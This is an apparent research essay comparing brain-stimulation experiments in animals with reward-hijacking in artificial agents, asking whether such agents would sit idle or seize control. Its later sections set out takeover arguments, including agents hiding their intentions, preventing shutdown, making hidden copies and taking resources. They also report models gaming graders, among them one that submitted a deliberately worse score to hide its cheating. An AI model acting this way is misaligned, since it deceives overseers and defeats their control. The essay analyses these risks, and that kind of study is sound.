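A rested rat with a working lever may do nothing to protect it because the rat doesn't foresee losing it. Protecting a reward means giving up some of it now to avoid losing more later. An animal will do that only if it expects a threat, knows how to counter it, and cares enough about future reward. The macaques that wouldn't let go of their control needed none of this, because the experimenter was already pulling at it.

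### What protection costs

Take again the agent that gets a reward of 1 per step and runs a 1% risk at each step of losing the supply for good. It can keep collecting, or it can first spend ten steps on protection, earning nothing, after which the risk falls to 0.1% per step. The old risk still applies while it works, so there is about a 10% chance that it loses the supply before it finishes. With discount factor $\gamma$, the expected returns are:

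$$V_{\text{collect}}=\frac{1}{1-0.99\gamma}\qquad V_{\text{protect}}=\frac{(0.99\gamma)^{10}}{1-0.999\gamma}$$

The top of the right-hand fraction shrinks everything the agent will earn later, because those rewards start ten steps late and may never come.

| Discount factor | Keep collecting | Protect first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 74 |
| 0.9999 | 99 | 821 |

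With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that protects its reward would lose nearly all of its discounted return. With a discount factor of 0.9999, protection multiplies the return by about eight. Protecting the reward and leaving it unprotected are equally good at a discount factor of about 0.978, where a reward 31 steps away is worth half as much as an immediate one.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows about the risk and how to reduce it. If an agent with a discount factor of 0.9999 did not know that levers could break, it would keep collecting, just like the agent with a discount factor of 0.5.

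### How far ahead does a rat look?

Rats discount brain stimulation that is delayed by only seconds. In *Dopaminergic Lesions of the Dorsolateral Striatum in Rats Increase Delay Discounting*, Tedford, Persons and Napier (2015) gave rats a choice between a lever that delivered a weak burst to the medial forebrain bundle at once and a lever that delivered a strong burst after a delay. With no delay, the rats chose the strong burst about 85% of the time. The researchers then lengthened the delay in stages, and by 15 seconds, rats with intact brains had shifted about 27% of their choices to the weak burst. Rats with damage to the dopamine supply of the dorsolateral striatum switched at shorter delays.

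We can use this to estimate roughly what protecting a lever would be worth to a rat. Suppose a rat values the strong burst twice as much as the weak one and stops preferring it when it is delayed by 15 seconds. Then $2\gamma^{15}=1$, which gives a discount factor of about 0.955 per second. If each step in the example above lasts one second, this factor is below the break-even point, and the rat should keep pressing. If each step lasts a minute, the factor per step is only about 0.06, and ten minutes of protective work would be worth almost nothing to the rat.

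Tedford's rats may have been more patient than this, since they probably still chose the strong burst more than half the time at 15 seconds. Animals also tend to discount less steeply at long delays than the formula implies. But even a discount factor of 0.99 per second would make a reward an hour away practically worthless.

Impatience doesn't seem to explain all of the rats' trouble with delay. When the researchers moved four rats straight from no delay to a 15-second delay, the rats pressed neither lever on more than half of the trials. Impatient rats should have taken the weak burst, which still came at once. After the researchers went back and lengthened the delay gradually, the same rats missed far fewer trials at 15 seconds. Tedford and colleagues suggest that a long gap weakens the association between a press and its result, or that the rats couldn't carry over what they had learned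 when the delay changed so suddenly. If a rat has trouble connecting a press with current that arrives 15 seconds later, it is unlikely to connect a precaution with still having current the next day.

Rats may look further ahead for food than for brain stimulation. Experiments on delayed food usually use delays of up to a minute, and Tedford and colleagues cite studies suggesting that stimulation loses its influence on behaviour faster than ordinary rewards do as the delay grows. They think this is because the current arrives all at once, whereas an animal has to fetch, chew and swallow its food. The short horizon may therefore be partly due to the kind of reward, and a rat might protect a food supply better than it would protect a lever that delivers stimulation.

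Impatience can also be sensible. *Why might animals remember?*, a review of animal memory, notes that in many natural environments future rewards are too unreliable to be worth waiting for. In the formula for an agent that keeps collecting, the chance of keeping the supply and the discount factor appear only as a product, $0.99\gamma$, so a less reliable supply has the same effect as a lower $\gamma$. An animal whose ancestors often lost whatever they waited for may therefore have evolved to act as though $\gamma$ were low, even in a laboratory where the reward always comes.

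### An urge that fades

A rat may also stop wanting the current soon after it stops receiving it. Rats quickly give up when their lever stops working. Each useless press might teach them that the lever is dead, or the urge to press might fade with time. In 1962, Howarth and Deutsch tested these explanations by taking the lever away for a short period after the last burst of current. The longer the lever had been away, the less the rats pressed when it came back. They couldn't make useless presses while it was gone, so time alone had weakened the urge.

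The rat does remember the stimulation, though. *The incentive of brain-stimulation reward* (Gallistel, 1969) was part of a line of work on how a rat's behaviour is driven by the reward it expects as well as the burst it has just had. Pallikaras and Shizgal think that the eagerness from priming wears off quickly, but that stimulation also leaves a lasting record of how rewarding it was, which guides the rat's later choices.

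A fading urge makes protection unlikely whether or not the lever is available. While the rat is at the lever, it wants the current badly, but it would miss a burst for every second it spent protecting the reward. It has plenty of time once the lever is gone, but by then it no longer wants the current much, so it would have to act for the sake of a desire it will have later.

### Does a rat know what it is working for?

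A rat that pressed a lever purely from habit, without knowing what the press would bring, could not plan to protect its supply. Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, tested whether rats think of stimulation as a particular reward. The rats first learned that one sound meant sugar pellets and another meant a second of light that stimulated their dopamine neurons. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for the light. In the final test, the researchers played the two sounds while both levers were available but delivered nothing. If a sound brought a particular reward to mind, the rat should press the lever for that reward, but if it only made the rat more motivated in general, pressing should increase on both levers.

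The light flashed 50 times a second for five rats. The sound for stimulation made them press the stimulation lever in particular, just as the sound for food made them press the food lever. The light flashed 20 times a second for another six rats, which is closer to how dopamine neurons fire when an animal gets an unexpected reward. The stimulation sound didn't noticeably change what these rats did. They pressed the lever when one press earned a burst, but their pressing dropped off when a burst took an average of five or ten presses. Recordings from other rats showed that both rates produced about the same number of nerve impulses in a second, but the faster flashes produced impulses that were closer together at the start and released more dopamine.

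Rats could still learn from stimulation at the slower rate. Millard and colleagues trained nine other rats to expect food after a light, then added a sound. Rats normally learn little about such a sound, because the light already leads them to expect food. But when the researchers stimulated the dopamine neurons 20 times a second as the food arrived, the rats learned to go to the food port on hearing the sound alone. They went less after the researchers made that food unappealing by following it with a drug that causes nausea, so the rats had learned from the stimulation that the sound led to that particular food.

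So a signal can train an animal without becoming something it will work hard for. But both the idle view and the seizure view assume that the agent pursues the signal itself. That seems true of rats at the high rates common in self-stimulation experiments. The groups were small, but other experiments also show that rodents keep track of what each lever delivers. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, found that rats reliably chose the stronger of two kinds of stimulation in sessions where the levers switched roles halfway through. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, three mice changed levers after the researchers swapped the working lever with the dummy.

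A rat receiving a strong current therefore has something it could want to protect. But none of these tests required the rat to look more than a few seconds ahead or to do anything except press a familiar lever.

### Acting for a need you don't yet feel

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, nonhuman animals can't act to satisfy a future need they don't feel now. A full animal, for example, would not prepare for tomorrow's hunger. Thom and Clayton (2015), in *Route-planning and the comparative study of future-thinking*, explain the reasoning behind tests of this hypothesis. If an animal can imagine a future situation vividly enough, it should feel some of the motivation that goes with it, which could change what it does today.

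Cebus monkeys seem to fit the hypothesis. The New York Times reports that they eat until they are stuffed and throw the rest of their food out of the cage, although they will have nothing to eat the next morning.

Naqshbandi and Roberts (2006), in *Anticipation of future events in squirrel monkeys (Saimiri sciureus) and rats*, ran a more careful test. They took away an animal's water bottle when it wasn't thirsty, then let it choose between a smaller and a larger amount of food that would make it thirsty. The water came back sooner if it chose the smaller amount. Squirrel monkeys, which had previously preferred the larger amount, switched to the smaller one, while rats kept choosing the larger one.

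The rats didn't give up a little food to shorten a thirst they didn't yet feel, which is close to the kind of failure that would explain why animals don't protect a lever that stimulates their brains. Researchers could run the same experiment with brain stimulation, removing the lever instead of the water and returning it sooner if the rat took less food. A rat that chose less food long after its last stimulation would be planning for a hijacked reward. I doubt rats would do this, given how they behaved with water, but they may treat stimulation differently.

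The squirrel monkey experiment used only two monkeys, and *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a review of the field, notes that rhesus macaques appear to fail the same kind of test. If the macaques that clung to their control were equally short-sighted, we would expect them to resist someone pulling at the control but make no preparations between sessions.

The best-known evidence against the hypothesis comes from western scrub-jays, which hide food to eat later. On six days, eight jays started the day in one of two compartments. In one they got breakfast, powdered so that they couldn't store it, and in the other they got nothing for two hours. On the last evening, the researchers unexpectedly gave them whole pieces of food and access to both compartments. According to *Time in mind*, a review of research on time and memory, the jays hid about 16 items in the compartment without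 breakfast and about 5 in the other, even though they weren't hungry. They had never been able to store food there before, so they couldn't have been repeating a behavior that had been rewarded.

But the jays might prefer to spread food around, storing each kind where they have seen less of it. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment designed to distinguish this preference from planning. Eurasian jays, a different species, visited three compartments in turn for nine days while the food alternated between two kinds. A compartment might have offered peanuts, then macadamia nuts, then peanuts again, so that macadamia nuts were due next. A bird that planned ahead would store peanuts there, because it could expect macadamia nuts on its next visit. A bird that spread its food around would store macadamia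 nuts, because it had found them there only once.

The nine jays did neither and instead spread both foods evenly over the compartments. A second experiment, which alternated food with no food, gave the same result. These results count against both explanations for Eurasian jays, although the birds may just have failed to follow two overlapping cycles. They don't directly show what the scrub-jays were doing in the simpler experiment.

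In other experiments, researchers fed jays so much of one food that they lost interest in it, but the jays still stored that food if they would lack it later. Amodio and colleagues point out that those experiments ran over several sessions, so the jays may have remembered which choice had turned out well. The same problem affects many experiments in this field. According to the memory review, the strongest evidence comes from the crow family. It includes an experiment, designed jointly by scientists on opposite sides of the debate, in which New Caledonian crows prepared for several possible futures.

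Rats can look ahead over short distances. The review describes rats that received a mild shock in one part of a track. When they later approached that part, brain cells that normally fire at particular places along the track fired in sequence, tracing the path from the rat's position to the place of the shock, and the rats avoided that place. A rat can apparently anticipate a danger a few steps away, which might be enough to keep it off an electrified grid but not to make it prepare for an experimenter who will remove the lever tomorrow.

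Some animals do seem to take account of competition for a future supply. Thom and Clayton discuss a study that followed five wild chimpanzees for 275 days and found that they adjusted their behaviour to other species' competition for their breakfast fruit. Chimpanzees might do the same for a hijacked reward, which makes them more interesting subjects than rats for testing the seizure view.

### Hoarding without a plan

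An animal can secure a supply without foreseeing a shortage. A rat can bring back up to 120 food pellets in half an hour. Hunger increases hoarding, but rats also hoard when they are not hungry. Jays without suitable food will hide stones, which have no obvious later use. Natural selection can produce hoarding if animals that store food survive the winter more often, even if none of them knows that winter is coming.

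In 1967, Herberg and Blundell reported that electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus made rats hoard food. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* found that feeding and reward overlap in the same region. A rat with an electrode there might therefore collect food while it received a hijacked reward. Although this would resemble the seizure view, the rat would be hoarding because the current had triggered an old habit, not to protect its reward, since the food would do nothing to keep the current coming.

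A short planning horizon isn't enough to explain why animals leave a hijacked reward unprotected. Many animals that can't plan far ahead still protect their food, because they have evolved a habit of hoarding it. No animal has evolved a habit of protecting electrodes or levers, and as far as we know, a rat can't work out that it should. A machine might learn a habit of securing its supply from past training and, like hoarding animals, do so without planning.

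### People with electrodes

People can plan years ahead, so we can test this explanation by looking at people who have electrodes in their brains. If poor foresight stops animals from protecting a hijacked reward, these people should protect theirs more than animals do.

The Next Web reports that two of Robert Heath's patients in the 1960s, B-10 and B-12, pressed buttons to stimulate their own brains and described extreme pleasure and an overwhelming compulsion to repeat it. But Heath decided when they could use the buttons, so they had little more control over their supply than a rat has.

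Later patients took their stimulators home. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) describes a man with Parkinson's disease who found that switching his implant on and off gave him a feeling like morphine, and grew fond of doing it. It also quotes at length from the report of the most informative case, which Portenoy and colleagues published in the journal *Pain* in 1986.

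The patient was a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to treat chronic pain. Soon after the operation, she noticed that the current also produced erotic sensations. They were strongest when she left the stimulator running at 75% of its maximum and often turned it up to full for short bursts. At her worst she did this all day, neglecting her family and hygiene. She kept going despite a lasting sore on the finger she used to turn the dial and several episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat.

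She frequently tampered with the stimulator to try to make it stronger. A rat in a box cannot change the equipment that produces its reward in this way. But she was trying to get a bigger reward immediately, which takes little foresight. Obtaining a spare stimulator or hiding hers from people who might take it would have been much better evidence for the seizure view.

At times she did the opposite and begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator. *The Erotic Button*, an online retelling of the case, says that she asked her family. Each time, she demanded it back after a short break. She could evidently foresee what the stimulator would do to her, and so she tried to get away from it. An agent that cared only about its reward signal would never ask for such limits. She also cared about other things, at least when the craving eased, so her behaviour is a poor guide to how such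 an agent would act.

Her demands to have the stimulator back look more like protection. But like the macaques, she was reacting to a present loss. She may also have had little reason to prepare for a future one, since people seem to have given the stimulator back whenever she insisted. In the worked example, an agent whose risk was already 0.1% would gain nothing by spending ten steps without reward to lower it to 0.1%, whatever its discount factor.

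During the last two years before the report, her compulsive use came with attacks of anxiety, a sense of being detached from herself, excessive drinking of water and "virtually complete inactivity". Her case is about as close as any real one comes to the idle view. She was inactive even though she had an adult human's ability to plan and could leave the device running, so she didn't have to keep working the dial as a rat has to keep pressing its lever.

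Her illness could explain much of that. She was in chronic pain, and *The Erotic Button* reports that her score on a memory test fell from about 96 to 64 after the implant. A person who is ill, anxious and losing her memory may be inactive regardless of her reward signal. The pleasure was also doubtful, since by the same account she called the sensation a "pleasant discomfort".

People who can plan may also stop planning when they crave something. Tedford and colleagues note that people with drug or gambling problems choose small immediate rewards over larger delayed ones more often than other people do. If the stimulator had the same effect, she may have planned only a short way ahead for the current, even though she could still think about next year. Her case is some evidence that the ability to plan isn't enough to make someone guard a hijacked reward, but it doesn't show what a healthy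 person would do if they planned far ahead, had no other goals and faced a real threat to the supply.

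## Which of these limits do artificial agents lack, and does lacking them lead to seizure?

An animal's limits come from its body and evolutionary history, whereas a machine has similar limits only if its hardware imposes them or its designers build them in.

### Satiation

A reinforcement learner doesn't satiate by default. Its return gives the millionth reward the same weight as the first, apart from the discount for delay. Designers can add a cap, but capping each reward has very different effects from capping the total.

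The imaginary agent with the camera in The Conversation never gets a reward above 1 per step, but it always has a reason to do more, because it can always make its future rewards a little more certain. Olds's rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus also kept stimulating themselves, although the bursts of current never got bigger.

A cap on each reward does make an agent less willing to gamble. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that gets a reward of 10 per step for making paperclips. It could instead enter a new reward function that gives it $10^{10000}$ per step, but it might have to fight people who tried to stop it. For a reward that large, it would start the fight even with a 1% chance of winning.

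Now suppose that no reward can exceed 1 per step, that honest work safely yields $r$ per step, and that losing the fight ends all reward. Work is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, and a fight with probability $p$ of winning is worth $p/(1-\gamma)$, so the agent fights only if $p>r$. An agent that earns 0.9 per step from honest work needs a better than 90% chance of winning, while one that earns 0.05 would fight with a 10% chance.

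A cap on total reward can remove the motive for seizure. An agent that values only its first 1,000 units of reward has no reason to guard its supply after collecting them, much as Olds's septal rat stopped after pressing the lever about 1,000 times in a day. Until it reaches the cap, though, the agent has as much reason as any other to keep the supply running.

A cap on total reward can also fail to stop an agent that is unsure whether it has reached the cap. *Superintelligence 12* summarizes Bostrom's example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always does better by becoming more certain than by stopping. Suppose success is worth 1 and the agent is 99.9% sure of it. A recount that makes it 99.99% sure is worth only 0.0009, but the agent still recounts because no other action would gain it more. If the effort of each recount subtracted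 0.001, it would stop. A total cap therefore works better in an agent that is averse to effort, as animals are.

### Bodily needs

A machine needs electricity and working parts, but it has no drive like hunger that makes it seek them. Hunger can pull a rat away from its lever even if the rat doesn't know that food keeps it alive. A machine without such a drive would secure its power supply only if it understood that a power cut would end its reward. Its needs could then give it a reason to seize resources, rather than compete with its hijacked reward as a rat's needs do.

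An artificial agent's closest equivalent to a food ration is a compute budget, which limits how much processing it can use before it stops. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents Under Resource Constraints* analyses agents that may have to stop when they run out of a resource, a prospect that changes how they behave. The people who use an agent may not face the same constraint, so its incentives can differ from theirs.

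A compute budget restrains an agent only if the agent can't extend it. An agent with 100 steps left and a reward of at most 1 per step can collect no more than 100 if it can't get more steps, so it has no reason to pursue anything that would bring reward only after those steps. But if it could get another 900 steps by deceiving an operator or breaking into a server, the budget would give it a reason to do so.

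### Fatigue

Software does not get tired as muscles do, and current AI systems can keep working through very long tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, measured by the time it takes a human expert, for a model to succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports estimates of about five hours for the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test included few very long tasks.

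METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks they could finish was doubling every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that requires judgment.

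Fithian (2026) explains in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that these figures measure how long a task takes a human, and that a model may finish much sooner. Fithian also finds that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so successive doublings aren't equal steps in ability.

Still, a model that completes a week's work must take many early steps whose benefits come only at the end, whereas Tedford's rats had trouble with a delay of 15 seconds. A model's mistakes can build up until the task fails, but this isn't fatigue, because rest wouldn't help.

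Being able to do long tasks is different from caring about the distant future. A builder can plan a house over many months without caring what happens to it after the last payment. METR's results show that machines are overcoming one of the limits animals have, the inability to carry out a long plan, but not how much a machine values reward next year.

### Tolerance

Programmers often rescale rewards during training by subtracting a recent average. If an agent fixed its reward at the maximum, the rescaled signal would soon fall to zero. This resembles tolerance, but its main effect is to stop further learning, so the agent would keep doing whatever it had already learned to do.

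Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, built something closer to tolerance into the reward. Their simulated agents searched a grid for food and received a reward of 1 for each step they spent on it. Each agent kept an estimate, $Q$, of the discounted reward that would follow from an action. For some agents, the program modelled habituation by subtracting $Q$ from the reward they received.

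Their learning rule implies that habituation shortens an agent's horizon. Let $r$ be the reward from an action and $Q'$ the estimate for the best action after it. For an agent that habituates fully, the estimates settle where

$$Q=(r-Q)+\gamma Q' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q=\frac{r}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{2}Q'$$

The equation on the right is the ordinary one for an agent with half the reward and half the discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 therefore chooses as though its discount factor were 0.495. It values a permanent supply of 1 unit of reward per step at about 0.99 instead of 100, so it has almost no reason to give up reward now to protect that supply.

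But habituation didn't make the agents idle. In one experiment, the food moved to a different corner every 1,250 steps. Over a lifetime of 5,000 steps, ordinary agents collected an average of 840 units of reward and habituating agents collected 1,483. A smaller simulation suggested that ordinary agents did worse because they had come to value the old location so highly that they took a long time to give up on it.

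The most successful agents, which averaged 2,846, habituated and also compared each reward with a fixed aspiration level. With an aspiration level of 0.9, an empty square gives a reward of −0.9, which drives the agent to look elsewhere. Dubey and colleagues note that an agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would get a positive reward on empty squares and probably never find the food. This agent could score well without achieving anything, as Eurisko could after it changed its own rules.

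### Short planning horizons

Designers can choose how far ahead an agent looks. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes a "myopic" learner as one that picks each action to maximise only the next reward. He thinks even a dog that does tricks probably plans further ahead, since it may come into the room because that is where it gets treats.

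A less extreme option is to divide the agent's experience into episodes and have it count only the reward in the current one. Such an agent might still protect its reward until the episode ends, but it would have no reason to secure reward after that.

Several supporters of the seizure view recommend short horizons for this reason. Bengio and colleagues list short horizons among the ways to make an agent less dangerous. Cohen designed a system called Boxed Myopic AI, which seals the machine and a human operator in a room for each episode. Tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal, so the machine can't use the outside world to affect any reward it is designed to maximize.

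In his prize-competition essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen doubts that many developers would choose this design, because setting it up would be "a bit of an ordeal". Many people will also want machines that pursue long-term goals. Training on longer tasks also pushes developers away from this design, since an episode must last at least as long as the work it rewards.

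So machines can lack all five limits, and commercial incentives mostly favour removing fatigue and short horizons.

### Why some expect seizure

Bostrom's argument starts with an agent that already has the maximum reward. More resources can't increase that reward, but they can reduce the risk of losing it, and some risk nearly always remains. *Superintelligence 12* calls the general result "infrastructure profusion", in which an agent turns most of the available resources into infrastructure for its goal, to people's detriment. The argument assumes that the agent values reward in the distant future, that extra resources keep reducing the risk, and that the agent gains more than it loses by using them.

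Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's 2022 paper also tries to explain how an agent would come to pursue the signal in the first place. It concerns an agent that plans over the long term in an environment it has to learn about, and it makes six further assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at thinking up explanations of how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
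3. It isn't strongly biased against the idea that its reward comes from the physical signal.
4. It can cheaply run an experiment to tell whether the signal or the intended goal determines its reward.
5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

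The first four assumptions lead the agent to pursue the signal, and the last two allow it to take control. The agent then competes with people for energy, which it uses to protect the signal. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the paper, this would leave us no energy for things like growing food.

Cohen's essay discusses where each assumption might fail. An agent that has only ever seen chessboards may be strongly biased towards thinking that reward comes from winning at chess, so the third assumption is doubtful for it. Cohen thinks agents that work in the real world are less likely to have this bias. A short horizon undermines the fourth assumption, because an experiment could use up much of the time the agent cares about.

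Even so, he gives only a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignore the argument will violate at least one assumption. He calls his estimates deliberately optimistic, but they are personal judgments, and nobody has yet built an agent capable enough to test them.

The step from wanting safety to taking all the energy also needs care, because a fight with humanity could itself end the reward. Suppose an agent gets 1 per step and has a probability $h$ of losing its supply for good at each step. It can attempt a takeover that removes all risk if it succeeds and ends all reward if it fails. The attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success, $p$, satisfies

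$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{1-(1-h)\gamma}$$

| Risk of losing the supply per step | Chance of success needed at $\gamma=0.99$ | Chance of success needed at $\gamma=0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% |

A patient agent with an insecure supply would attempt seizure even at very poor odds, while a less patient agent with a secure supply would need to be nearly certain of success. Threatening to switch a machine off might therefore make it more willing to fight. The table leaves out quieter precautions, such as an agent making hidden copies of itself, which might protect the reward at much less risk.

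Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the fact that the computer storing an agent's reward is part of the world the agent can act on. If the agent understands how its training works, it may realize that every past success ended with a high number in a particular memory location. Writing to that location directly would give it the maximum reward at every step.

The agent's operators might notice and switch it off, so it would also need to prevent that and to secure its electricity and spare parts. Until it had a workable plan for a takeover, it would do better to hide its intentions and gather power. So a machine that seems obedient could value its reward and be waiting until it can take over.

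This argument assumes that the agent adds up reward "from now to the end of times", understands its own training, and has the means to act. It also assumes that a trained agent keeps trying to maximise the rewards it expects, even if its makers no longer send any. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) makes the same general prediction about capable reinforcement learners, provided their available actions make such a takeover possible.

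### Removing a brake doesn't start the car

Lacking an animal's limits does not by itself give an agent a motive to seize anything. To seize anything, the agent must also value future reward, recognise threats to that reward, and be able to do something about them.

An agent that never gets full, tired or used to its reward but has a discount factor of zero would press its lever forever and never guard it. An agent that gets full but will be hungry again can have a strong reason to protect its food supply. So satiation doesn't determine whether an agent has a motive to seize. A long horizon matters much more, but it isn't sufficient either, because an agent such as a chess program can search many moves ahead even though it has no model of its power supply.

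The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Superintelligence 12*, makes a broader version of this point. He argues that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that the human urge to dominate is a product of natural selection. Bostrom, Cohen and Bengio don't assume that machines would have this urge, since their agents take control only to protect their reward. But Pinker is right that intelligence alone doesn't supply the goal, so the case for seizure depends on something making the agent want its future reward.

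### Would training make an agent want reward?

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, argues that training with reward doesn't generally produce an agent that pursues reward, because reward strengthens whatever thinking led up to it. Suppose people press a button to reward a robot when it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot has been attending to rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to clear up rubbish. Later it may discover that it could press the button itself, but it has never learned to want that. It may even avoid the button, because pressing it would make the robot stop caring about rubbish.

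Turner adds that selecting agents for a result needn't produce agents that want that result. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people try to have as many descendants as possible. But he accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would kill people and then hijack its reward forever. So the dispute is mainly about whether training produces agents like AIXI.

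Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward in each new game and then do more of it. Cohen thinks an agent that learns this strategy for new games would try it elsewhere and find that it works there too. The first part of his argument is convincing, since an agent can't master an unknown game without finding out what scores points. The second part is less certain, because a person can try hard to score points without wanting to tamper with the scoreboard.

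Both sides also point to humans, who mostly don't live for reward. Turner takes this as evidence that trained machines needn't either. Cohen replies that people have innate desires they didn't learn from reward. Teenagers, for instance, feel attracted to others before having any romantic contact. He suspects that evolution also gave us an aversion to some ways of faking reward, such as chewing food and spitting it out when we are already full.

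*6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* proposes that the human brain has an "Approval Reward" that strongly shapes our social behaviour, morality and self-image. If so, people may restrain themselves for a reason separate from the five limits, and a machine without this reward could be more ruthless than a person with the same intelligence and patience.

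*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests a position between Turner's and Cohen's. Training favours agents whose behaviour gets them selected, and an agent can behave this way while pursuing any of several goals that correlate with selection. Reward is one of these goals, so training could plausibly produce reward-seeking agents, but it could also produce agents with other motivations.

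Modern language models also weaken one of Turner's arguments. He originally asked why an agent would think about reward early enough in training for those thoughts to be strengthened. But language models learn from human writing, including writing about how AI training works, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that such models could think about reward from the start, and that training might strengthen those thoughts.

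### Do language models seek reward?

It's hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model aims to do what people ask or to get a high score, because the same action usually achieves both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, about the preferences of the model's developers and of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. They then trained two copies of the model on documents that gave the developers and the grader opposite preferences, swapping those preferences between the copies.

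To check the method, they first used it on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete the task only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. More training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

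Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. The ordinary gpt-oss-120b model shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's preferences, while a version trained to cheat on tests for reward shifted 86 points.

These results count against the claim that trained models don't pursue reward. But they come from particular tasks, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in one setting and not in another. Their measure also can't distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader for another purpose, such as to avoid being changed. And a model can seek a high score on its present task without seeking high scores later.

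The closest case to an agent protecting a hijacked reward comes from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It recognised a threat to its score and acted before anyone noticed the cheating. No rat pressing a lever for reward has done this. But the model was protecting one result on one task, which required no long-term plan or extra resources.

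Researchers could adapt the method to look for a motive to seize reward. They might train one copy of a model to believe that its grader will keep running whatever happens, and another to believe that someone will soon replace the grader with a stricter one. If only the second copy interfered with the replacement, even though this lowered its present score, that would be evidence that it valued future reward enough to protect it.

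Without such a motive, a reward-seeking model may be fairly easy to manage. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that a typical reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions. Different copies therefore don't share a goal, and people could satisfy many of them with few resources. The essay still predicts that models of this general kind will pose an enormous risk of loss of control once they become vastly more capable than humans.

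Trying to remove reward-seekers could also make things worse. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, developers would probably notice a simple reward-seeker, for example by honestly telling the model in experiments what they will reward. If they train such models away carelessly, they may be left with models that aim to gain influence over the future and are better at hiding it. Those models would have a motive to take control even if they didn't care about reward.

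## What happened when artificial agents were given needs that can be satisfied?

If biological limits keep hijacked animals passive, giving a machine similar limits should change what it does once it controls its own reward. Nobody seems to have tested this fully. Researchers have built agents with needs they can satisfy, and agents that can hijack their reward but have no such needs. But none of these agents had a hijacked reward that it could lose and knew how to protect.

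### An agent that could reset its own needs

The most detailed experiment is Metoyer's, from November 2026. An agent in a small grid has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It gets a reward of almost 1 for reaching the goal quickly, 0.1 for reaching it on the last step and nothing for failing.

The agent also has three artificial needs: to see new views of the grid, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step until the agent relieves it. The drive is the sum of the squares of the needs, so it starts at $3\times0.5^2=0.75$. As in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, reward is the fall in drive, so the agent can't earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt at the task, however often it relieves them.

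Metoyer gave some of the agents an extra action that set all three needs to zero. The action was always available and carried no penalty, and an agent that used it on the first step collected the full 0.75 at once.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent was reaching the goal in at least 90% of attempts by the end. Agents that could reset their needs solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents that couldn't. In a second task, where the agent had to unlock a door and pick up a ball, agents that could reset their needs solved 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 for those that couldn't.

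The needs alone did not hurt performance. In one version of the door task, agents without needs solved it in 11 of 20 runs, and agents with needs but no reset solved it in all 20. Agents with both needs and the reset solved it in only 1 of 20.

### Why the agents failed

The agents satisfied their needs and did no useful work, even though they could have gotten much more reward by resetting their needs and then doing the task. The result therefore supports the idle view less than it first seems to.

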